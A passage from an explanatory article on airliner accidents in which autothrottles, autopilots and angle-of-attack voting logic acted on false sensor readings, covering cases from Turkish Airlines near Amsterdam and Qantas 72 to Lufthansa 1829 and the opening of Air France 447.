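| 10:24:46 | about 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft meets the glideslope |
| 10:25:10 | about 900 ft | falling | Crew selects full flaps, then a landing speed of 144 knots |
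| 10:25:23 | about 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed falls through the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | about 460 ft | 107 knots | Stick shaker starts |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | stalled | A pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | ground | | Last recorded data, with the nose 22° above the horizon |

Idle thrust looked right for the first minute because the crew wanted to lose both height and speed. The aircraft did what they had asked until its speed fell below 144 knots, only 24 seconds before the stick shaker activated. Its speed had fallen by an average of about 0.7 knots per second since it intercepted the glideslope, but now fell by an average of 1.5 knots per second as full flaps and a growing angle of attack added drag.

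The signs were all visual: the word "RETARD", the speed, the rising nose, and the frame of the airspeed indicator, which changed colour and flashed at 126 knots. The captain was still working through the landing checklist and asked the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew. Turkish Airlines required crews to finish such work by 1,000 feet in that visibility or abandon the approach. The Flight Safety Foundation counts the crew's disregard of these rules among the main causes.

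The autothrottle then interfered with the recovery. When the stick shaker activated, the first officer immediately pushed the column and thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, probably interrupting the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. In retard mode, it does this whenever a pilot stops pushing the levers forward, until someone disconnects it. A pilot disconnected it three seconds after the warning began but left the levers at idle for another six seconds. By then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. According to the Board, an immediate and correct response to the stick shaker would have kept the aircraft flying normally.

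### How the two systems produced a stall

On an approach, the autopilot controls the path and the autothrottle controls the speed. Let m be the aircraft's mass, v its airspeed, T its thrust, D its drag, g the acceleration due to gravity and γ (gamma) the angle of its path above the horizontal. In still air,

m dv/dt = T − D − mg sin γ.

The autopilot held the flight path angle γ at the slope of the beam, about 3° downward. The autothrottle should have adjusted the thrust T to bring the speed v to the selected value. Once the false height reading fixed T at idle, nothing on the aircraft was controlling v. Drag exceeded the small forward pull of gravity along the slope, so the aircraft slowed.

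The wings still had to support the aircraft's weight as it slowed from 144 to 107 knots. Lift equals ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the air density, v is the airspeed, S is the wing area and C, the lift coefficient, grows with the angle of attack up to the stall. The loss of speed cut v² by 45%, so C had to rise by a factor of (144/107)², or about 1.8. The autopilot raised C by lifting the nose, which was 11 to 12° above the horizon by the time the captain took over.

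Without the autopilot, the same loss of thrust would probably have been easier to notice and less dangerous. An aircraft trimmed for 144 knots tends to lower its nose as it slows, so it would have sunk below the glideslope but kept more of its speed. The autopilot instead held the aircraft on the glideslope, so the loss of thrust showed only in its falling speed and rising pitch.

Neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle malfunctioned. The autopilot received the true height from the right-hand altimeter. When the Dutch investigators fed negative heights labelled as normal into autothrottles of the same make, the autothrottles responded as designed. But neither system had a rule for abandoning its target when the other stopped performing its function.

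### Why no alarm identified the false height

As the aircraft descended through about 8,400 feet, a landing gear warning sounded for about a minute and a half, with a short break. It sounded several more times before the final descent. The warning is meant for crews who are about to land with the wheels up. It came on because the wheels were up and the height reading was −8 feet, so it drew attention to the landing gear even though the gear was working.

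The pilots nevertheless found the faulty instrument. The captain said "radio altimeter" after the first warning, and at 10:24:36 the safety pilot said that they had a radio altimeter failure. They did not know that the autothrottle depended on it. Neither their manuals nor their training covered the consequences of a bad left altimeter. The first officer was flying on the right autopilot and the right altimeter was working, so a pilot could reasonably have thought the fault harmless. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, treats the accident as an "automation surprise", in which automation does something that its users neither ordered nor expected.

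The cause of the bad reading remains uncertain. A radio altimeter calculates height from the echo's delay, which is about four millionths of a second at 2,000 feet. The manufacturer suggested "direct coupling" as the cause, in which the signal leaks straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one, arriving almost at once and giving a height near zero. The investigators could not confirm this, because the crash had ruined several antennas and cables, and the surviving parts worked properly in tests.

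The missing alarm also made it harder to write a procedure for pilots. Since 2004, a manual that crews and mechanics consult before departure had warned against using the associated autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was inoperative. The Board asked Boeing to consider the same rule for faults that arise in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist must start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and that this one produced no alert or flag. It also objected that the rule would unnecessarily deprive pilots of working systems. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the warning but thought Boeing should have told pilots about the problem in 2004.

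In June 2004, before the Amsterdam accident, Boeing's Safety Review Board considered two flights on which negative height readings had triggered the autothrottle's retard mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that there was no safety problem. It believed that such an event was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough indications to intervene. The first reason does not account for faults that begin higher up and persist. In the Amsterdam accident, the mode engaged at 2,000 feet and was still engaged at 460.

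The second reason held for most crews. The retard mode had engaged on two other recent flights of the accident aircraft, and both landed safely. But neither crew reported the problem, because it did not recur on the way home or could not be reproduced on the ground. Data from 1,143 flights of that aircraft over ten months showed 148 erroneous heights, and pilots had reported only a few of them, so Boeing was judging the risk from a small part of the evidence.

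Some 737s already compared the readings of their two altimeters. From 2006, new aircraft with a Rockwell Collins autothrottle had software that blocked the retard mode if the two heights differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had a Smiths autothrottle that could not use this software. The comparison would have rejected a reading of −8 feet when the other altimeter showed 2,000, although the Board found in tests that it did not prevent every unwanted activation.

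### Birgenair 301

On Birgenair 301, the autopilot and autothrottle both acted on the same false reading. Learmount reported for the trade outlet FlightGlobal that the aircraft, a Boeing 757, had stood at Puerto Plata without pitot tube covers since 23 January 1996. During take-off on 6 February, the captain noticed that his airspeed indicator was not working properly. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-200*, he continued with speeds called out by the first officer, and his own indicator seemed to recover after lift-off.

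The blockage can explain the apparent recovery. A completely sealed pitot tube keeps the air pressure it had on the ground. As the aircraft climbs, the static pressure outside falls, and the computer converts the growing difference between the two pressures into a rising airspeed. (An iced tube that can still drain loses its pressure instead, and its reading falls.) In a standard atmosphere, a tube sealed at sea-level pressure would produce a reading of about 305 knots at 4,700 feet, however fast the aircraft was flying. At that altitude, the captain's indicator read 350 knots when the real speed was about 220, according to the Aviation Safety Network, a database of air accidents.

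The captain had engaged the centre autopilot, as was normal, and it took its airspeed from his side. The automation raised the nose and reduced power because the airspeed appeared too high. Two advisory messages appeared, one about the rudder ratio, which limits rudder movement at high speed, and one about Mach and airspeed. Neither showed which pilot's reading was false. The pilots could have compared three airspeed readings and rejected the captain's, but they did not check the standby indicator.

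The Dominican investigators concluded that the false indications confused the crew, who did not respond to a stall warning (Flight Safety Foundation, *Erroneous Airspeed Indications Cited in Boeing 757 Control Loss*, 1999). The aircraft hit the sea about five minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

### Air Algérie 5017

On the night of 24 July 2014, the Spanish airline Swiftair was flying a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 from Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, to Algiers for Air Algérie. The autothrottle had been active since take-off and the autopilot since about 10,500 feet, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The aircraft climbed to 31,000 feet near a storm, and the crew did not switch on the engine anti-icing.

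The false readings came from pressure sensors at the engine inlets. This aircraft's thrust control relies on the engine pressure ratio (EPR), which is the exhaust pressure divided by the inlet pressure. Ice over the inlet sensor can make the measured inlet pressure too low and the ratio too high. For example, if the true pressures are 40 units at the inlet and 80 at the exhaust, the true ratio is 2.0. If the iced sensor reads 36, the computed ratio is about 2.2. An autothrottle capped at 2.0 will then limit the exhaust pressure to 72, so the true ratio is 1.8 and the engine produces less thrust than the reading indicates.

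Having two engines gave little protection, because ice affected both. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an MD-83 near Gossi* records that the ratio for the right engine became false about two minutes after the aircraft levelled off, and the left engine's followed about 55 seconds later. Comparing the engines during that interval might have exposed the fault. Afterwards both readings were wrong in the same direction, and the cockpit thrust gauges, which use the same sensors, would have looked normal.

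In level flight, an aircraft slows when thrust is less than drag. The autothrottle limited thrust based on the false ratio, and the autopilot held 31,000 feet by raising the nose as the aircraft slowed, until the wing stalled. *Final Report Accident near Gossi Mali to MD83 24 July 2014* (2016), by Mali's accident investigation commission (CEAIAC), found that the crew had been slow to recognise the falling speed and rising nose. They did not react to the airframe shaking or to the stick shaker, and they took no action to recover from the stall. All 116 people on board died.

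Inexperience does not explain the pilots' actions, since the captain had 10,007 hours on the type and the copilot 6,180. The investigators had no usable recording of the pilots' voices, and the BEA, which took part in the inquiry, said it could not fully explain what they did, according to Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems*. The investigators called for wider anti-icing protection and better procedures and training, which partly repeated lessons from Air France 447.

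### The flight of 8 June

Another Swiftair crew had a similar problem 46 days earlier, on 8 June 2014. Their MD-83 was cruising at 33,000 feet with its autothrottle engaged when its speed began to fall. The crew noticed, lowered the nose and switched on the anti-icing before the aircraft could stall, and the flight continued normally, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Incident McDonnell Douglas MD-83 EC-JUG, Sunday 8 June 2014*.

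The two flights show that a crew could survive the loss of speed with simple actions. Lowering the nose of the MD-83 would have reduced its angle of attack, and no automatic system would have pushed it back towards a stall once the autopilot was off. The 737 MAX crews, by contrast, had to overcome a system that repeated its command. The case that better handling would have prevented the accident is therefore stronger for Air Algérie 5017 than for either MAX crash.

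It is harder to say why one crew reacted and the other did not. The June crew flew in daylight above a layer of cloud. SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014* notes that the July crew flew at night without outside visual references. The July crew was also steering around a storm. Both crews worked for the same airline, so its training programme alone cannot explain the difference, though the pilots may have had different amounts of recent practice.

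### The conviction of Swiftair

On 28 September 2026, the Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over the Air Algérie crash. It fined the company €225,000, the maximum penalty, and ordered it to pay about €300,000 to associations that had joined the case, according to ABC Color's *Francia condena a 225.000 euros a la española Swiftair por siniestro aéreo* (2026).

The court held that negligence in Swiftair's training had "certainly contributed to the accident", according to MyJoyOnline's *Families welcome guilty verdict over Mali crash that killed 116*. HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă*, citing Reuters, reports that the judges rejected some of the prosecution's arguments about inadequate preparation. But they found that the captain had not undergone a proper proficiency check and that the crew had not flown enough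 refresher flights after a period of inactivity. Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d’Air Algérie* reports that prosecutors had also argued that the captain missed a compulsory refresher session on anti-icing.

Swiftair had given neither pilot any training or checks on approaching and recovering from a stall, according to the accident investigation's final report, as described in Algérie360's *Crash du vol Air Algérie au Mali* (2026). The airline had scheduled that training for November 2014, four months after the crash.

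Swiftair blamed deficiencies in the aircraft and in the manuals from Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, but the court rejected that argument. The defence also argued that nobody could be certain what the pilots had said to each other, and pointed out that Spain had closed its own case without charges.

The objection about the missing recording has some merit. Investigators can know that the pilots lacked stall training without knowing why they failed to act, so the court went further than the investigators when it found that the lack of training certainly contributed. But stall recovery training teaches pilots to respond when a stick shaker starts, and these pilots did not respond to one. The finding about training also doesn't resolve the technical weakness, which was that ice on two sensors could stop the autothrottle from providing the thrust the aircraft needed.

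Swiftair said it regretted the judgment and that its training had met the standards in force. The airline had ten days to appeal.

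## Backup sensors that did not help: when voting let the false reading through

The 737 that crashed near Amsterdam had a second radio altimeter showing the correct height, and Birgenair's pilots had two other airspeed readings, but the automation on both aircraft acted without comparing the readings. Airbus designed the flight control computers of its A320 and A330 families to vote on angle of attack, but false readings still got through on at least three flights. On Qantas flight 72, on 7 October 2008, the vote failed to reject a single faulty unit's errors because of their timing. On XL Airways Germany flight 888T, seven weeks later, and Lufthansa flight 1829, on 5 November 2014, two sensors froze and kept giving matching readings.

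### Qantas 72

The A330 had left Singapore for Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air when, at 04:40:26 UTC, one of its three ADIRUs began sending spikes, brief wrong values mixed in with correct ones. The ATSB thinks the unit's processor was probably combining the value of one parameter with the label of another. The unit marked its inertial data, such as pitch, as invalid but continued to label its air data, including AoA, as normal.

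Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded, although an aircraft in steady cruise could hardly be both too slow and too fast. The captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the display on the other side of the cockpit.

At 04:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly, reaching 8.4° below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The recorded vertical acceleration, which is 1 g when an aircraft stands on the ground, fell to −0.8 g, and it was probably below −1.2 g at the rear of the cabin. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb. A weaker pitch-down followed at 04:45:08, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western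 Australia, and landed at 05:32. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

### How the computers chose an angle of attack

For most quantities, the A330's flight control computers use the median of the three readings. Angle of attack was an exception because vane 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can be off by a similar amount, which would make the median wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept vane 3 for comparison.

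The computers read the three values every 40 milliseconds. Somewhat simplified, they followed these rules:

1. If one reading differs from the median by more than a set threshold for longer than a second, reject all air data from that ADIRU for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, use the average of AoA 1 and AoA 2, and limit how fast the result can change.
3. If AoA 1 or AoA 2 moves too far from the median, ignore both and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
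4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the average of AoA 1 and AoA 2 as they stand at that moment. For this one sample, apply neither the rate limit nor the comparison in rule 3.
5. Return to rule 2.

Airbus included rule 4 because it judged 1.2 seconds to be the longest time the aircraft could fly on a remembered angle of attack during a dynamic manoeuvre. The computers then had to take in a fresh value before they could hold one again. The rule was also safe against the obvious faults. If a vane jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers removed it under rule 1 after one second, before the held value expired. If it produced one short spike, the spike was over by the time the computers took in a fresh value.

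The algorithm failed only when a reading went wrong, recovered within a second, and was wrong again 1.2 seconds after the first error began.

### A spike of 50.6 degrees

Airbus's engineers reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulator that they had built while developing the aircraft. They fed it pairs of spikes and varied the length of the later one until the simulated elevators moved as the real ones had. The best match looked like this:

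| Time since the first spike began | AoA 1 | AoA 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | a spike shorter than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 s | about 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average of the two readings, (50.6 + 2.3)/2. Two functions responded to it. High angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators 4° nose-down. Anti-pitch-up compensation, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to raise its nose at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6°, for the 10° total on the flight recorder. While both were active, the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch.

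The rate limit prolonged the nose-down command. Airbus had included it to keep sudden false jumps out of the calculation, but the jump had already entered under rule 4, and the limit then slowed the return to the true value. The spike lasted about 0.4 seconds after the holding period ended, while the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers switch to alternate law when the angle-of-attack value they are using exceeds 30°, and alternate law has no high angle-of-attack protection. With AoA 2 at 2.3°, any spike above 57.7° would have taken the average past 30° and left only the 6° command from the anti-pitch-up function.

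Another safeguard disabled working flight control computers instead of the faulty ADIRU. Each computer has a channel that issues commands and a channel that monitors them, and the two sample AoA at slightly different moments. During the spikes, the two channels calculated different elevator positions, so the monitoring channels reported faults in the computers, and control passed from one computer to another. At the second pitch-down, no computer remained that could run normal law, and the system switched to alternate law. Airbus could reproduce this pitch-down only with at least four spikes and two holding periods. The faulty ADIRU remained in the comparison because its AoA spikes were too short for rule 1.

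### Why review and testing missed the flaw

Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting a different one. The A330 and the four-engined A340 first used the A320's algorithm, which did not hold old values. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand vanes temporarily gave the same wrong value, and the computers rejected the correct vane on the left. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this and added the 1.2-second hold. The redesign made the aircraft vulnerable to a single sensor that was wrong at particular moments.

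Engineers then reviewed, simulated and tested the new version. The safety assessment of the flight control system, more than 2,000 pages long, identified the danger that a falsely high AoA could cause a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause it described was two sources being wrong at the same time, and it put the probability of that below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered failures of a single ADIRU, including spikes, and had concluded that the algorithm could handle them all. It knew that AoA spikes could occur on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The ADIRU manufacturer's analysis of how its unit could fail did not include repeated spikes.

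Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem, because engineers mostly choose tests that confirm the stated requirements or reproduce known faults. Only someone who already suspected rule 4 would think to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB thought that systematically examining every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially at the transitions between them, would probably have exposed the problem. This is impractical for an entire flight control system but much easier to justify for a small change to a critical part of it.

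The investigators also named some simple precautions that would have prevented or weakened the pitch-downs, such as rejecting implausible angles or comparing AoA with pitch. They were cautious about recommending them with hindsight, because each extra check adds complexity and may introduce errors of its own. The history of this algorithm supports that caution. But an airliner in level cruise cannot have an AoA of 50°, and a check to reject such a reading would have been very simple and would not have required anyone to foresee the timing of the spikes.

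Earlier flights had given little warning of the problem. A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only known flight on which false AoA data from one ADIRU had caused a pitch-down. The same unit on the same aircraft had set off false stall warnings for half an hour in September 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. Some spikes must have reached the flight control computers on that flight too, but evidently not with the spacing needed to cause a pitch-down.

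One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure, so the ATSB found that the flaw was within the permitted range. However, the true rate could be as high as twice that limit. If such events happen at random, a single occurrence in 28 million hours is compatible (at 95% confidence) with any true rate from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

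The bureau had better grounds for classifying the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Anti-pitch-up compensation works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up, so it would not have been active on an approach. When Airbus simulated a false activation of the remaining protection just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing.

### XL Airways 888T

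XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased A320 to its owner, a subsidiary of Air New Zealand. On 27 November 2008, two XL pilots took off from Perpignan in southern France to check the aircraft's systems. The aircraft also carried a pilot and three engineers from Air New Zealand and an engineer from New Zealand's aviation authority.

Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, according to FlightGlobal. Water entered at least two of the three and froze at cruising altitude. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed fixed until the end of the flight.

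A vane that freezes in steady cruise gives a nearly correct reading at first, because the true angle is hardly changing. The error grows when the aircraft slows down and needs a higher angle of attack to support its weight. After about an hour, the crew returned towards Perpignan and tested the normal-law stall protection, at 3,000 feet according to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose towards the stall, but sensors 1 and 2 still gave the cruise angle, so the protection did not activate. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

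The crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes in its account of the final report, and they lacked training and experience in flights of this kind. James Albright's case study of the accident adds that they had no specified test procedure, which encouraged them to improvise. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a conference paper on the investigation, criticizes the crew more sharply for demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A demonstration takes for granted that the protection works, but a crew checking it must allow for failure and fly high enough to recover from a stall.

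### Lufthansa 1829

Six years later, the same kind of blockage had the opposite effect on a passenger flight. An Airbus A321, a longer version of the A320, left Bilbao for Munich at 07:48 local time with 109 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the flight in its *Interim Report* (2015).

It was raining at take-off. About eight minutes later, as the aircraft passed 19,500 feet in air at −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other. The flight recorder stored 4.2° for one and 4.6° for the other, while Airbus's analysis gives 4.5° for both. The readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half.

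The A321's stall protection uses two limits, and both fall as the Mach number rises. Once the AoA reading passes the lower limit, called AlphaProt, the computers control the angle of attack directly. The upper limit, AlphaMax, is the highest angle a pilot can command with the stick fully back. As the aircraft climbed and accelerated, AlphaProt fell towards the frozen reading. The captain's display showed this as a rapid rise in the speed at which the protection would activate.

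The co-pilot, who was flying, believed the indication. He reduced the rate of climb so that the aircraft could gain speed, and at 08:03:52 he disconnected the autopilot and briefly lowered the nose. These are reasonable responses when an aircraft is getting too close to a stall, but here the higher speed lowered AlphaProt further, and disconnecting the autopilot removed a 1° margin. The protection activates at 1° above AlphaProt when the autopilot is on and at AlphaProt itself when it is off. At Mach 0.675, AlphaProt was 4.2°, so a reading of 4.5° was 0.7° below the threshold with the autopilot on but 0.3° above the threshold with it off.

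The computers began to push the nose down as soon as the autopilot was off. Over 15 seconds, the co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the pitch still fell from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the disconnection, he said the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* puts the loss of height at 4,000 feet.

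### How two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

The A321's computers compare each AoA reading with the mean of all three. If the two frozen vanes read a and the working vane reads b, the mean is (2a + b)/3. Each frozen vane differs from the mean by |b − a|/3, and the working vane differs by twice that, 2|b − a|/3. As the true angle moves away from the frozen value, the working vane therefore always crosses the rejection threshold first.

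On the Lufthansa flight, the computers rejected the working vane at 08:04:54, about a minute after the protection had activated. This had little immediate effect, because the computers use only the first two sources in their calculations as long as they accept them. The working vane therefore had no influence on the commands even before the computers rejected it. The A320 belongs to the same family, and the same rule would explain why a working third sensor could not have saved the XL Airways flight.

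Airbus had known such a double failure was possible since it designed the A320. But it based its low probability estimate for the A330 on the ADIRU manufacturers' failure analyses, which don't reliably predict double failures if water or ice can reach several vanes at once.

A trade article reposted on Grams Luftfartsblogg (2019) describes an A330 incident before the Lufthansa flight in which analysis suggested that the cone-shaped plates under the AoA sensors had contributed to icing and a blockage. Early in 2013, operators were told to replace them with flat plates. But the manufacturer of the Lufthansa sensors examined all three with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that explained why two had stuck. Without a known cause, nobody could be confident that a different mounting or more careful washing would prevent another case.

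### Why switching off an air data unit helped

For nearly an hour, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the Lufthansa aircraft level. The autopilot would not engage. The automatic trim could not relieve him because the protection, once active, stops the trim from moving further nose-up than its position at activation. The crew confirmed that their airspeed was correct by checking it against published values for pitch and engine power. They found no procedure for their situation.

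The crew asked the airline's technicians for help by text message. The aircraft had already transmitted the three AoA values automatically at 08:11, but its fault display indicated a fault in sensor 3, which was still working. The technicians suggested looking up the AoA values and, if necessary, switching off the third air data reference (ADR), the air data part of an ADIRU. The crew switched it off at 08:36, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. By 08:52 the technicians had realised that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. They proposed switching off ADR 1 and ADR 2, and five minutes later wrote that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough.

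The crew switched off ADR 2 at 08:59, and the aircraft immediately handled normally again. The flight control computers had rejected ADR 3 almost an hour earlier, so they now had only one source and nothing to compare it with. They therefore changed to alternate law, which ended the protection. ADR 1 was still sending its false 4.5°, but no function was using it to push the nose down. The automatic trim worked again. The autopilot did too, because it relied on a separate pair of computers that the crew had reset earlier and that still had two acceptable sources. The aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

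The crew regained control by leaving the computers with too few air data sources for voting. This remedy was hard to find because pilots would ordinarily want to keep the two sources that the computers classed as healthy and distrust the third.

### One kind of fault, opposite results

The XL Airways and Lufthansa flights differ mainly in what happened to the speed after the vanes froze. Let f be the frozen reading and P(M) the value of AlphaProt at Mach number M. The protection acts when

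f > P(M).

This condition does not include the true angle of attack. If the vanes freeze in fast cruise and the aircraft then slows down, P(M) rises and the condition remains false even as the wing approaches a stall. XL Airways 888T lost its protection this way. If the vanes freeze during a climb and the aircraft then accelerates, P(M) falls below f and the protection activates even when the wing is far from a stall. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator, states that in the Lufthansa case two probes were blocked and the protection activated as the Mach number increased.

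A similar calculation shows how close the Lufthansa crew came to losing control altogether. When the protection is active, the stick commands an angle of attack between AlphaProt (stick released) and AlphaMax (stick fully back). Assume for simplicity that the command rises in proportion to s, the fraction of the stick's backward travel. With X(M) for AlphaMax, the nose stops dropping when the commanded angle equals the frozen one:

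P(M) + s[X(M) − P(M)] = f, so s = [f − P(M)] / [X(M) − P(M)].

At Mach 0.675, with limits of 4.2° and 5.8° and a reading of 4.5°, s is 0.3/1.6, or about a fifth of the stick's travel. The aircraft sped up in the descent, which lowered both limits. By the time it was flying level at Mach 0.79, the crew needed two-thirds of the travel. At a somewhat higher Mach number, AlphaMax would have fallen below 4.5°, s would have exceeded 1, and pulling the stick all the way back would not have stopped the descent. Airbus warned all operators of the A320 family about this on 8 December 2014.

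### Which designs were at fault

On Qantas 72, the ADIRU malfunctioned and the flight control computers processed their inputs as programmed, but Airbus's algorithm was flawed regardless of any bad luck with the sensors. Two of the three angle-of-attack readings were correct throughout, so a median would have stayed at about 2.3° and the aircraft would have flown on. Airbus had a legitimate reason for giving up the median, but rule 4 let one source influence the flight controls without comparing it with the others.

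The Lufthansa computers also processed their inputs correctly, but most of the sensors were wrong, and a vote cannot detect that. The fault was visible over time, however, because two vanes gave constant angles for an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, turned, dived and levelled off. When the BFU tried to establish how often sensors stick, it found that some airlines already checked their data for such constant readings after flights. Detecting them in flight would be harder, since a good vane also moves very little in smooth cruise, and a test that wrongly rejected good vanes would remove the aircraft's stall protection. Still, the lack of any such test is a weakness of the design, and so is a protection that could override a pilot based on two sensors exposed to the same weather.

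On XL Airways 888T, the automation had the same weakness, but more of the responsibility lies with people. The protection stayed inactive because its sensor readings showed a normal angle of attack. On an ordinary flight, the crew would probably have landed without ever needing it. The accident required someone to leave the sensors uncovered during washing and a crew to fly deliberately towards a stall at 3,000 feet. The Lufthansa crew made no comparable mistake. They were climbing normally on a scheduled flight when the protection put the aircraft into a descent. A false activation is therefore a more serious design problem than a failure to activate, although the Lufthansa flight ended without injuries. Airbus openly accepted the trade-off in its provisional instruction to crews, which was to switch off two of the three air data references if the protection activated falsely and fly without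 it.

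## Air France 447: automation that rejected the readings and handed over

The Lufthansa crew stopped a false stall protection by forcing their flight control computers into alternate law. On Air France 447, an Airbus A330, the computers switched to alternate law by themselves. Unlike MCAS, they compared readings from different sensors. When the readings conflicted, they disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, leaving two copilots to fly an undamaged aircraft. All three displayed airspeeds were correct again about a minute later, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

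### Ice in three heated tubes

The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris at 22:29 UTC on 31 May 2009 and was cruising at 35,000 feet when the captain went to rest, shortly after 02:00. He was 58 and had 10,988 flying hours. The copilot flying from the right seat was 32 and had 2,936 hours. A second copilot, aged 37 with 6,547 hours, took the captain's seat. The captain did not say in front of both men which of them would replace him, and the BEA found that the lead soon passed to the more experienced copilot on the left. A belt of tropical storms lay ahead. At about 02:08 the crew turned 12° to the left, probably to avoid echoes on the weather radar, and slowed to about Mach 0.8.

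High cloud near such storms can contain high concentrations of ice crystals. The crystals bounce off an aircraft's skin, so no ice builds up where a pilot might see it, but they can enter the open end of a pitot tube. The tube's heater melts them, and the water drains through small holes. If crystals arrive faster than the heater can melt them, they form a plug and the measured pressure falls. The plug usually clears after a minute or two, once the air contains fewer crystals. The investigators found no malfunction in the computers that controlled the heating.

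The right-hand airspeed reading fell first, just before 02:10:05, and the left-hand reading dropped for less than a second at almost the same moment. The autopilot disconnected because it needs at least two air data sources that it classifies as valid. The drops also triggered a check that Airbus had designed for events such as icing in several pitot tubes, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The third airspeed reading fell about two seconds later, and the autothrust disconnected.

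The BEA worked out how long each display was wrong:

| Airspeed display | False from | Correct again |
|---|---|---|
| Left pilot's | about 02:10:08 | about 02:10:36 |
| Right pilot's (the pilot flying) | 02:10:07 at the latest, perhaps with interruptions | about 02:11:06 |
| Standby instrument | about 02:10:07, with a brief recovery | about 02:11:06 |

The right-hand display could have shown the correct airspeed again about 20 seconds sooner. The pitot tube that normally fed it was clear by 02:10:46, but the left-seat pilot had switched the display to the third air data source, whose tube was still blocked. He was probably trying to give his colleague a good reading, and he had no indication of which source to trust.

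### From cruise to stall

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft 8° to the right within two seconds. The right-seat pilot took the controls and moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop to level the wings. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds and started a steep climb.

The BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain. The nose had just dropped by about 2° in turbulence. The false airspeed had also lowered his displayed altitude by about 330 feet, and he may have tried to regain it. Surprise probably made the movement larger. The investigators had more trouble explaining why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or still been trying to climb out of the cloud, as he had wanted to earlier. They found that his seat position was normal for a man of his build.

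The pilot's inputs were decisive. In a simulation without them, the aircraft rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude changed little. At that height, a climb uses up speed quickly. If thrust equals drag, ½v² + gh stays constant, where v is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the altitude. An aircraft that climbs 3,000 feet from a true airspeed of 470 knots slows to about 390 knots, in thinner air that gives less lift.

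The left-seat pilot said they had lost the speeds and were in alternate law, then began reading out failure messages. He could not easily see how the right-seat pilot was moving the other sidestick. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, by about 02:10:27 he had noticed the climb and told his colleague to go back down. The right-seat pilot agreed and pushed forward several times, but not enough to stop the climb. When the left-hand airspeed reading became correct again, it showed 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the disconnection.

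At 02:10:51, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The aircraft was near 37,500 feet, with an angle of attack of only about 6°. The right-seat pilot selected full thrust and pulled back again. Pilots usually learned this response to an approaching stall near the ground, but at this height only lowering the nose could have restored a safe angle of attack. Within about six seconds, the airframe was probably shaking hard. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, with its pitch and angle of attack both at 16°, and began to fall.

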